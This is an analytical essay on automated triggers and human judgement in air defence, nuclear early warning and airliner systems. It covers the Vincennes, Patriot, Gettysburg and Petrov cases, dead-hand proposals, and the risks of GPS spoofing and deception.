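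In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which used the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The airliner was climbing, and Aegis supplied accurate altitudes, but the crew reported that the plane was descending like an attacking fighter. The display showed no rate of climb, so operators had to compare altitudes taken at different times, during a battle with Iranian boats. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA with experience of similar systems in combat, had argued in the 1970s for displaying the rate of climb, but was overruled. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting lasting a few hours.

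The Patriot evidence also fits Ding's account. Operational tests had already shown that the software might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and nobody fixed the flaw. But operators' training did not cover the problem either, which supports Hawley.

Hawley and Ding disagree less than their starting points suggest. Hawley also blames the waterfall model, and Ding cites him at length. They disagree about how much a better crew could have done with the same equipment. Ding doubts that experienced operators would have greatly reduced the risk, because the faulty IFF left them with little time or information to overrule the software. The British inquiry gives some support to each view. The crew would probably have spared the Tornado if they had held fire a little longer, but they fired because of a label based on criteria that were set too broadly.

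Ding's four cases are not enough evidence for his general claim. Three are accidents in systems developed by the waterfall model. In the fourth, an Air Force software team worked closely with users and succeeded with the program that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. That program did not have to identify targets under fire, and the evacuation lasted 17 days. Patriot's nine apparent successes in 2003 also came from waterfall software. We cannot tell from accidents alone how much more often waterfall systems fail than others.

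Neither explanation fits Dhahran well. Closer contact between programmers and users might have told the programmers that batteries were running for days, as Ding argues, but once the Army had the Israeli data, the simplest remedy was a clear message stating how many hours a battery could safely run. Greater alertness would not have helped the crew, because their equipment gave no sign of the fault.

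Hawley acknowledges that the Army improved after 2003. Crews now learn that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But in 2017 he wrote that training was still too short, that the Army moved operators to other jobs before they became experts, and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

### USS Gettysburg and the missing IFF replies

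The Navy had always relied more on people. Kahn and colleagues write that several trained sailors took part in each Aegis identification, and that a 1991 training manual warned them that IFF equipment might be faulty. In an emergency, however, the manual required the crew to assume that a contact was an enemy if there was too little time and no correct reply.

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first hit a jet, and its two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The Navy's investigation, summarised in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, found that the ship had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing such missiles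 at the strike group.

Every source of evidence that might have corrected this was weak that night. The ship's IFF was not working, and the sailors on watch did not know. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share positions, had been failing for weeks. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), observers aboard also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly".

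The crew thought the IFF query was working, so they treated the missing reply as evidence. They believed they were in the bottom row of the table above, but they were in the top one. Aegis could have helped by marking IFF as unavailable, so that the crew would not have counted a missing reply as evidence. The investigation also found that the officer directing the battle took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire after the first reports of a mistake.

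Investigators held the captain responsible. They concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available, although earlier decisions, some outside the captain's control, had limited that information. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, too little questioning from others aboard, and poor cohesion in the strike group. It does not mention IFF or software.

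Navy officials told reporters that the IFF fault affected other ships besides the Vincennes, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting Aegis deficiencies. This fits Ding's complaint that official inquiries tend to examine the people at the consoles more closely than the development of their equipment. He counted more than 70 references to the captain in the Navy's report on the Vincennes and none to RCA.

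### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, still applies while the department prepares an update that the White House ordered in 2026. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot or define "appropriate", and the appropriate level may differ between weapons and situations.

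Its other requirements are more concrete:

- **Testing:** The department must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. Dhahran and the Vincennes are both arguments for this. Ding reports that in the Navy's early Aegis tests, crews could often deduce the direction, timing and type of the next threat.
- **Displays and controls:** Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, receive clear feedback on the system's status, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Gettysburg's watch had no such feedback about IFF, and in 2003 the tactical director did not realise that readying a launcher would release a missile.
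- **Training:** Commanders and operators must learn the limits of the system's autonomy, including what an enemy might do to exploit them.
- **Responsibility:** Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need. Aegis and Patriot in their automatic modes are generally exempt from these reviews because they defend ships and bases under human supervision, so the ordinary rules on testing, displays and training matter most for them.

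Hawley's experience is a reason to look at how the services apply those rules. Air defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a similar demand for "positive human control". He found that nobody had clearly defined the term and that the demand had little effect on how the Army developed or used the systems. In practice, he wrote, officials considered the demand met if someone was sitting at the console.

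## False alarms in nuclear early warning

Officers who watch for a nuclear attack have more time than a Patriot crew, but a mistake could do far more harm. A missile fired from Russia can reach the continental United States in less than half an hour. Leaders who ignore a true warning may lose many of their missiles on the ground, while acting on a false one would start a nuclear war. Lewis notes in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that a US president can send a launch order in minutes and cannot cancel it afterwards.

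*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes two demands on the American system, known as "always/never". The system must always be able to carry out the president's order to launch, and it must never allow a launch by accident or without that order. These demands conflict because most safeguards against an unwanted launch also make a wanted one slower or less certain.

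### From the satellites to the president

In the United States, a warning of missile attack passes through five steps:

1. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine within minutes of lift-off.
2. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain pick up the missile in mid-flight and track it.
3. Analysts at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, check whether the radars confirm the satellites and calculate where the missile will land.
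4. If they judge the threat real, the president joins an emergency conference with senior officials.
5. The president decides, and the military sends any order to the launch crews.

According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, planners set aside at least five minutes of the half hour for the launch sequence, which leaves at most 25 for detection, assessment, the call to the president and the decision. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than 10 of those minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast would leave even less time.

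Launch on warning means firing missiles on the evidence of sensors, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The argument for it is that missiles in silos cannot move, so an attacker can target them in advance. A 1968 history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, suggested that launch on warning was the best military response to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos (National Security Archive, 2019). The United States adopted the posture in 1979 under the name "launch under attack".

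Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, argues that neither the United States nor Russia needs this option, because much of each arsenal would survive even a massive attack. If he is right, *M* in the earlier rule for weighing the two errors is only the harm of losing the silo missiles, while *F* is the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. If *F* is 100 times *M*, launching makes sense only when leaders are more than 99 percent sure. Supporters of the posture would put *M* higher, arguing that an enemy who expected to destroy the silos unopposed would be more tempted to try.

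### What dual phenomenology adds

To be certain that a warning is real, the United States relies on dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service describes as using two independent sources based on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. Sunlight can cause a false infrared detection without producing a radar echo, and a radar fault produces no heat for an infrared sensor to detect. According to the Nautilus Institute, US Strategic Command's instructions call for comparing the two sources to set the threat level when satellites detect a possible launch.

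Confirming a satellite warning with radar takes time, because a radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. The delay is longer for hypersonic weapons, which can glide lower than a ballistic missile and change course. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that two different types of satellite sensor might replace the satellite and radar pair for these weapons. That would be faster, but two sensors in space share more ways to fail than a satellite and a radar do.

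Dual phenomenology also protects only against sensor errors. Sensor data pass through computers and communication lines to the displays that officers watch, and a fault along the way can make the displays show an attack that no sensor has detected. This happened in the United States in 1979 and 1980.

### November 1979: an exercise on the live displays

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers showed a large Soviet missile attack. Bomber and missile forces went on alert, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. The data came from a training scenario that had got into the live warning system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and most accounts say they rejected the alarm after about six minutes.

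A training run also caused a false alarm in the Soviet Union. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, collected the known Soviet and Russian cases from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). This one occurred on 13 January 1978, during a demonstration for a visiting party official at a radar site in the Far East. The commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling headquarters. The computer reported a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the reported missiles would have landed.

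Marking training data so that live displays reject it, or running exercises on separate computers, helps prevent an exercise from being mistaken for a real attack. Checking whether the attack is plausible would not catch the error, since a good exercise is meant to look real.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2023) gives the fullest reconstruction of the next alarms, based on declassified documents and a Senate report. Duty officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had one set of displays showing data directly from some of the sensors and another showing NORAD's analysis of all of them. A possible threat led to a telephone conference between command centres, which could be escalated through two further levels. Only the highest level brought in the president.

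On 3 June the false numbers appeared on the displays that carried NORAD's analysis.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds |
| 02:27 | The command sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:31 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
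| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon calls a first-level conference |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer raises the conference to the second level |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD gives a formal "no" |
| 02:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

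Crews shut down their engines soon after starting them but stayed aboard. NORAD contradicted the display within three minutes, but the alert lasted 33 minutes. According to a Senate report, the escalation to a second-level conference at 02:49 was meant to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous, because all the command posts were already convinced by then that the data were wrong.

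The fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines. NORAD issued its formal "no" in three and a half minutes, but Strategic Air Command kept its alert going for 17 minutes.

Investigators traced the errors to a computer chip that cost 47 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, partly to test that the lines were working. The chip randomly put the digit 2 into that message, which fits the counts of 2, 200, 220 and 2,020. This fault does not explain the display of 6 missiles on 6 June or the brief display of 9,000 on 28 May. NORAD later changed the message format.

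A simple software check could have caught much of this. At one point a display showed that 220 missiles had already landed, although nothing had exploded. The receiving computer could also have compared the count with the direct sensor data on the neighbouring display.

Kimball repeats a more alarming story about that night from Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. By his account, a military assistant woke him to report 2,200 incoming missiles, and he was a minute from calling Carter to recommend retaliation when he learned the alarm was false. The story fits poorly with the declassified record, in which NORAD denied the attack almost at once and the conference never reached the level that includes the president. Brzezinski would not have known this, though, if he had heard only the number of missiles.

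Podvig draws a discouraging lesson from the June 1980 false alarm. The officers could see sensor data showing no attack, but they still gave great weight to a screen of random numbers. Their checklists told them how to respond to that screen and did not cover a display that nobody trusted.

### September 1983: Petrov's alarm

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15, a centre south-west of Moscow that controlled the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computers reported a missile launched from the United States, then four more. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong.

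Podvig writes that the operators then checked the pictures from the satellites' sensors, which did not confirm any launch, but Chatham House, the London research institute, writes in a 2022 study that poor weather prevented visual confirmation. Either way, Petrov had no independent evidence of an attack and reported the alarm as false, by most accounts about five minutes after it began. He later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. An official commission found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting, while other accounts blame sunlight reflected onto the infrared sensors.

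Podvig's account of the Soviet command system contradicts the popular belief that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Kania (2018) repeats this belief in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, writing that a more trusting officer might have brought about "worldwide thermonuclear war". Podvig's account also contradicts Kimball's claim that Petrov refused to pass the alert to Moscow.

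The computer's alarm apparently went up the chain automatically, as far as the General Staff. Petrov's report followed, giving his assessment of the alarm. Three levels of command stood above the satellite centre: the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Each could have compared the alarm with other evidence, including radar data. Earlier alarms had reached the General Staff fairly regularly.

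If every level had believed the alarm, the General Staff would have called the country's leaders, who could have issued what Podvig calls a preliminary command. In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command connected the links that would transmit one. Before ordering a launch, the leadership would then have waited for confirmation, which normally meant nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

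The Soviet Union considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. Its planners chose to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, because they were confident that enough missiles would survive and because the country had no radars abroad to give its leaders several extra minutes. In the early 1980s the military began moving towards launching while an attack was still under way, but only after the first explosions. "Launch under attack" therefore meant something more cautious in Soviet planning than in American planning.

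Podvig concludes that a catastrophic outcome was extremely unlikely. His argument about procedure is persuasive, but few records survive, and nobody can know how frightened leaders would have behaved. A preliminary command would also have removed one barrier to a launch during a very tense month. In an earlier essay (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2022), Podvig still credits Petrov with courage for insisting that the computer was wrong, since Petrov could not know what would happen otherwise.

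### January 1995: a real rocket

The Norwegian case differs from the others because the sensors correctly detected a rocket. On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than any rocket previously launched from that site, and it flew towards the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres. A Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected it, and the warning system appears to have generated an alarm.

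Norway had announced the rocket launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The rocket's course and the lack of further launches suggested that it was not an attack. Accounts differ on who in Moscow rejected the alarm and how quickly.

President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal that connects Russia's leaders in a crisis. Podvig doubts this. No independent source with knowledge of the system has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Even if the terminals had been in use, the leaders could at that stage have issued only the preliminary command, and there is no report that they did.

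### Which checks a programmer could have written

Petrov's most famous reason for rejecting the 1983 alarm was that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. This is easy to code as a rule requiring a minimum number of launches. But an enemy who learned of the rule could attack the command centres with fewer missiles than the minimum. The rule also would not have screened out the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when displays showed hundreds or thousands of missiles.

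A check for radar confirmation is also easy to code, since it is the basic form of dual phenomenology. The computer would only have to wait until the missiles should have come into radar view. This wait used up most of the time the Soviet Union had to respond, which is one reason its planners did not want to depend on warning.

A less well-known reason was the alarm's reliability rating. According to Chatham House, Petrov became suspicious because the computer gave the alarm its highest rating, which the system technically could not reach in those conditions. A programmer could cap the rating according to the lighting, but someone who understood the lighting problem well enough to do that would probably have corrected the original fault.

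Petrov also knew that the system was new. The military had accepted it for service only nine months earlier, 12 of its satellites had already failed, and he had spent weeks debugging its main computer. Software can store a record of failures and use it to lower its confidence, but the system's designers were unlikely to program in that much doubt because they took particular pride in leaving the assessment to computers instead of people.

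Of Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm, his belief that the United States would not attack without warning required the most knowledge of the context. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner 25 days earlier, killing 269 people, and Soviet intelligence was already searching for signs of an American first strike. These facts could have misled another officer into thinking an attack was likely.

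The next table applies four checks to the four alarms. It shows whether each would have exposed the error.

| Check | 1979 | 1980 | 1983 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few missiles for a first strike | No | Only in the first seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Display disagrees with the sensors' own data | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A second kind of sensor detects nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a wait | No, the rocket was real |
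| An advance notice explains the launch | No | No | No | Yes, if it arrives |

Engineers could code all four checks, which together cover every alarm, though no single check does. But the designers would have had to think of each check before the alarm it was needed for.

### Would Petrov have believed a better system?

Petrov's doubts came partly from the system's poor record. A more reliable system might have produced the same false alarm once in many years, and the officer on duty might have believed it. Hruby and Miller write that people tend at first to distrust automated advice that goes against their experience (a "trust gap") but, according to some research, later come to accept it even against their own expert judgement ("automation bias").

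Podvig's evidence supports the objection. He writes that the low reliability of Soviet equipment helped reduce the danger, because operators tended to read strange signals as malfunctions. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised it as a mistake and ignored it.

A more reliable warning system can still be safer, even if officers are more likely to believe its false alarms. Suppose a poor system gives ten false alarms a year and officers believe 1 percent of them, while a good one gives one false alarm every ten years and officers believe half of those. On average, officers would believe a false alarm once every ten years with the poor system and once every twenty years with the good one.

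10 × 0.01 = 0.1 false alarms believed per year

0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 false alarms believed per year

The better system gives one hundredth as many false alarms but cuts the risk only by half. If officers believed every alarm from it, it would be no safer than the worse system. They would also be wrong to believe every alarm, because real attacks are so rare that nearly all its alarms would still be false.

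Better displays could make a false warning harder to doubt. Hruby and Miller cite reports that NORAD is working on an AI system called Pathfinder, which combines military, commercial and government sensor data. Combining data can expose a false reading, but a single combined picture can also hide disagreement between sources that would have warned an officer. In 1980, the officers could telephone NORAD, where the staff knew what the sensors showed. Podvig points out that such a call would help much less if nobody at NORAD knew how an algorithm had produced its assessment.

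One solution is to give the officer on duty a separate way to challenge an automatic warning. In the Russian system, as Hruby and Miller describe it, the warning goes to the leadership automatically, while the officer reports separately and can argue that it is an error and should go no further. This formalizes the role Petrov played in 1983, but it still depends on an officer who is willing to disagree.

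### Perimeter: a trigger with people in it

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, to respond to a surprise attack on its leaders. Its command missiles fly over the country and transmit launch orders directly to missile silos if the normal links have been destroyed. The United States built the similar Emergency Rocket Communications System in the 1960s.

Popular accounts often present Perimeter as a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself. Podvig describes a reserve command post that could send the launch order only if several conditions held:

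- The leadership had already issued the preliminary command.
- Sensors had confirmed nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
- The post had established that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were lost.

Requiring all three conditions makes a false activation much less likely than under launch on warning, because sensors are far less likely to falsely detect a nuclear explosion than to mistake a flash of sunlight for a missile launch. However, a single nuclear explosion in Moscow, even an accidental one, could satisfy the last two conditions. The first condition is the strongest safeguard because it requires a decision by people who are still alive and able to talk to each other.

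It is not known how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had. Soviet documents from the 1980s discuss a fully automatic mode, which the leadership would have switched on during a crisis after notifying the enemy. The notice was essential because a secret threat cannot deter anyone. But the proposal lacked support among top leaders, and according to Podvig the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation and decide.

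### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two US specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed that the United States consider an automated response system. They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles would shorten the warning until the president had no time to decide. The system would use artificial intelligence to detect an attack, decide and direct the nuclear forces, with responses chosen in advance. They expected that an enemy who knew about it would see no advantage in a surprise attack.

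The proposal addresses a real weakness. A president with a few minutes, a confident military assessment and a short list of options may be deciding only in name, and responses chosen in calmer times could be better. But Lowther and McGiffin's proposal goes further than Perimeter because it is meant to solve the problem of short warning. A machine that acts on warning has to judge correctly whether its sensor data is accurate, and a machine that waits for explosions does not face the same problem.

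The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) objected that an AI might not have made Petrov's decision, and that adding more AI to nuclear command could worsen automation bias. Luke O'Brien's reply in War on the Rocks supported automation earlier in the process, where it could sort intelligence quickly and reassure leaders that no attack was coming. Hruby and Miller made a similar distinction two years later. They considered AI in communications and decision support potentially stabilising, but called automated retaliation highly risky and recommended against it, partly because there are very few real attacks or warning failures to train a system on, so developers would have to invent much of the data.

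Leveson's essay on nuclear command, published a month before the proposal, rejects the engineering that the proposal would need. Leveson attributes the absence of a catastrophe so far largely to conservative design, which relied on simple mechanical devices and kept software out of critical functions. She wants designers to remove unnecessary complexity, to prefer hardware where engineers can verify it more fully, and to keep AI out of nuclear command because nobody can show that it is trustworthy enough. The June 1980 alarms support her preference for simplicity. The constant missile-count message was a clever way to test the lines, but it meant that the failure of a cheap chip could produce a false report of an attack.

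Leveson's position also has a drawback. She concedes that software cannot be kept out of critical functions indefinitely, and refusing new methods could leave operators with more sensor data than they can interpret in time. The disagreement with Lowther and McGiffin depends mostly on whether the United States needs to respond within minutes. If its submarines can retaliate hours or days later, as Kimball's argument implies, a leader can wait for proof of an attack, and a slower policy would remove the problem that automated launch is meant to solve.

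Another article in War on the Rocks considers using an algorithm for the opposite purpose, to present evidence that an alert is false and advise restraint. If this algorithm wrongly rejected a real attack, the country would lose the chance to launch early but keep its surviving forces, whereas an automatic launch on a false alarm could not be undone. An enemy might try to deceive the algorithm, so leaders would still need to see the evidence behind its advice.

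### Rules on human control

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government's periodic statement of nuclear policy, committed the country to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. According to the online encyclopedia entry *Nuclear command and control*, a senior defence official told The Washington Post in February 2026 that this was still the policy for decisions on using nuclear weapons, and that no plan to hand those decisions to AI was under consideration.

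Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 states that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's order requires positive human actions, according to a January 2026 summary by the Congressional Research Service. The section is a statement of policy rather than a detailed prohibition, and it says less than the 2022 review about the information that reaches the president.

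Automation is most likely to grow in supplying that information. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of North American defense, told Congress that missile detection would be faster with a person "on the loop", supervising the machine, instead of "in the loop", and that it should work that way. A system could follow that advice and still leave the launch decision to the president, who would then be relying on an assessment that no person had made.

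International commitments are political and not legally binding. Four of the five major nuclear powers had agreed to statements that humans, not machines, should control nuclear decisions, according to a workshop report from the Federation of American Scientists (2025). The United States, Britain and France issued such statements in 2022, and China issued one jointly with the United States in November 2024. Russia was the exception, although Hruby and Miller quote a Russian researcher who says automation there has never replaced the human in the loop.

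None of these statements sets a minimum time for a person to decide, so a country can keep its promise of human control and still leave that person only a few minutes to recognise a false alarm. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were on their way, and the 2024 version extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be partly meant to make attackers uncertain, and that the underlying procedures have probably changed little. The Jamestown Foundation says China is also developing the ability to retaliate before an enemy's first strike lands, and warns of the same kinds of false alarm that the United States and the Soviet Union had.

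## How far the aviation lessons carry over to military triggers

Over Spain in 2014 and at Strategic Air Command in 1980, people had good data within reach and acted for a time on equipment that contradicted it. Resemblances like this tempt people to argue that militaries should copy the airlines. Kahn and colleagues, for example, draw lessons for Patriot and Aegis crews from Airbus and Boeing cockpits. Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

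1. Airliner automation and military triggers have the same structure.
2. They go wrong in the same ways.
3. Systems with the same structure and the same failures need the same remedies.

If all three claims are true, militaries should compare different kinds of evidence, limit what one activation can do, tell crews what has failed, and stop relying on a hurried person as the last safeguard. The claim about structure is sound, and the claim about failures is true of accidents but does not cover deception. The claim about remedies is the weakest, because the right remedy also depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, what happens if the system does nothing, and how much experience its designers can learn from.

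### Where the comparison holds

A 737's angle-of-attack vane, a Patriot radar and an early-warning satellite all send readings through some check to a rule that triggers a response, which a person may or may not be able to stop. The comparison with aviation is weakest for nuclear warning. MCAS moved the stabiliser within seconds, whereas the 1983 alarm went to several levels of command before anyone could have launched a missile.

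Their accidents are also similar. Frozen Airbus vanes and interfering Patriot radars both produced readings that agreed but were wrong. The filters on the Qantas aircraft and at Dhahran both failed in conditions their designers had not planned for. An engineer who knew only the aviation cases would have asked useful questions about the Patriot ones.

### False signals in airliner cockpits

Ice freezes vanes by accident, but an opponent can choose which sensors to deceive and when. Recent interference with airliners' satellite navigation has shown how such deception affects a safety system. Satellite navigation receivers work out position and time from very weak signals, which a stronger transmitter can drown out (jamming) or imitate (spoofing). A jammed receiver loses its position, which the crew usually notices, but a spoofed receiver reports a false position as if it were true.

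An airliner's ground proximity warning system relies partly on that position to judge whether there is high ground ahead. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from IATA, the main trade association for airlines, lists both possible errors, a false "pull up" call and no call when one is needed. The system only warns, and the pilot decides whether to climb. The fighters' Auto GCAS also relies on GPS, but it would start the climb itself.

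Reports of spoofing rose by 193 percent between 2023 and 2025, and reports of jamming by 67 percent, according to IATA (2026). These counts depend partly on how willing crews are to report, but aircraft recordings also show airliners losing the GPS signal more often, from 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These losses come mostly from jamming and similar causes, so they are weak evidence about spoofing.

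The Wall Street Journal (2024) reported that the number of flights affected by spoofing rose from a few dozen a day in February 2024 to more than 1,100 a day in August. Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* reported that in April 2026 Benoit Figuet, one of the researchers behind that count, put the number of flights affected by GPS interference at around 900 a day, a little under 1 percent of the world's airline flights. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of interference, so they are poor evidence of a decline.

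The effects outlast the false signal. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover. OpsGroup, an association of people who work in international flight operations, reported that false terrain alerts had become routine, sometimes coming hours after the spoofing, and that many crews were switching the warning off. A working group it convened called this its greatest safety concern. According to AIN's *OpsGroup Releases GPS Spoofing Workgroup Report* (2024), members feared losing decades of progress in preventing aircraft from flying into the ground.

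False activations can lead to false rejections, because crews who hear many false warnings may ignore a true one. Dutch pilots encountered spoofed positions 983 times in the first ten months of 2024. In The Irish Times' *You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems* (2025), the vice-president of their association said that dismissing a real warning was in many ways the main risk. The FAA's guide for pilots says that trust in cockpit systems, once lost, "can be difficult to regain". The guide's list of likely effects on crews, given in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), includes late or inaccurate responses to alerts.

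This evidence is about confidence and workload, and so far interference has rarely contributed to a crash. Figuet and the pilots' federation describe it as manageable. The most serious case is an Azerbaijan Airlines flight to Grozny on 25 December 2024. The crew lost GPS, reported "pull up" warnings and failed twice to land in fog. The aircraft later lost its main flight controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said in October 2025 that Russian air defence missiles aimed at a Ukrainian drone had exploded near the aircraft. Figuet does not consider the interference the primary cause, but he and the head of Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation think it kept the crew from landing before the aircraft was damaged.

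The interference comes mainly from militaries, which usually aim it at drones and missiles, and these airliners fly through it without being targets. An opponent who studied how a particular system responded and then aimed false data at it would probably do more harm.

### Why deception upsets the arithmetic

Calculating the reliability of a voting system requires a failure rate for each sensor. Deception has no stable rate, because the opponent decides when to try it. This weakens votes and cross-checks most. The repaired MCAS ignores its vanes' readings when they disagree, which works well when a bird damages one vane. An opponent who controlled both readings could defeat this check by keeping them in agreement.

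Timing makes this worse, because equipment faults happen about as often in quiet months as in a crisis, while an opponent has the most reason to deceive when people already expect an attack. The next table uses invented figures for a warning system that always detects a real attack.

| | Quiet month | Crisis, faults only | Crisis, faults and deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a real attack | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
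| Chance of a false alarm from a fault | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of a false alarm from deception | – | – | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 1% | 91% | 48% |

Officers would be right to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis than in a quiet month. But if they had learned about false alarms only from equipment faults, they would think the alarm was 91 percent likely to be real when the true probability was 48 percent. Petrov's experience with an unreliable system helped him in 1983, but it would have been a poorer guide to a forged alarm.

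### A third party that wants a war

The deception could also come from a third party. An article from the Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy at West Point, revives the idea of catalytic nuclear war, in which a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other. During the Cold War, people feared that a small or new nuclear power might deliberately set off an exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union.

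No such war has happened, but in 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too, before Israel's defence ministry exposed the story as false. A deceiver might also target both sides at once, so that each blamed the other. The article argues that short decision times and a policy of launching on warning would increase the danger.

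An automatic response would help a provoker by removing the most uncertain step, persuading officials. Suppose a third party values the war it wants at 100 units and puts the downside of an attempt, including the risk of exposure, at 10. If officials would believe a forged warning one time in 20, the expected gain is only 5, so the attempt isn't worth making. If a known rule responds every time, the expected gain is 100.

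Supporters of automatic retaliation rely on the same certainty, since an enemy who knows the response will come has good reason not to attack. That certainty deters a country that would suffer the retaliation, but it may encourage provocation by a third party that expects someone else to suffer it.

Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) describes a related dilemma for conventional weapons. Operators can control a weapon only if they can predict what it will do, but an enemy who can predict its behavior can manipulate it. Aviation has little of this problem, and designers try to make airliners as predictable as possible to their pilots. A military would want its own crews to predict a weapon better than the enemy can. It would have to teach them the weapon's rules thoroughly while keeping those rules secret, and the secrecy would also keep out independent reviewers.

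The danger depends on how hard the evidence is to forge. A false news story is easy to produce, but making infrared satellites and ground radars falsely detect the same missiles would be far harder. According to the article, an attack on early-warning systems is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, though AI is likely to make such attacks easier. The article's detailed scenarios are fictional. They are a reason to keep rumours and unverified images out of any automatic rule, but they are weaker evidence that someone could deceive a warning system that needs two kinds of sensor to agree.

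### Leveson's reply

Leveson does not think deception needs a separate kind of engineering, because a controller's wrong model of the situation leads to the same outcome whether a fault or an enemy caused the error. One example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. As Leveson describes it, the worm made the control system register the centrifuges as spinning too slowly, so the system sped them up and wore them out. A broken speed sensor could have caused the same damage.

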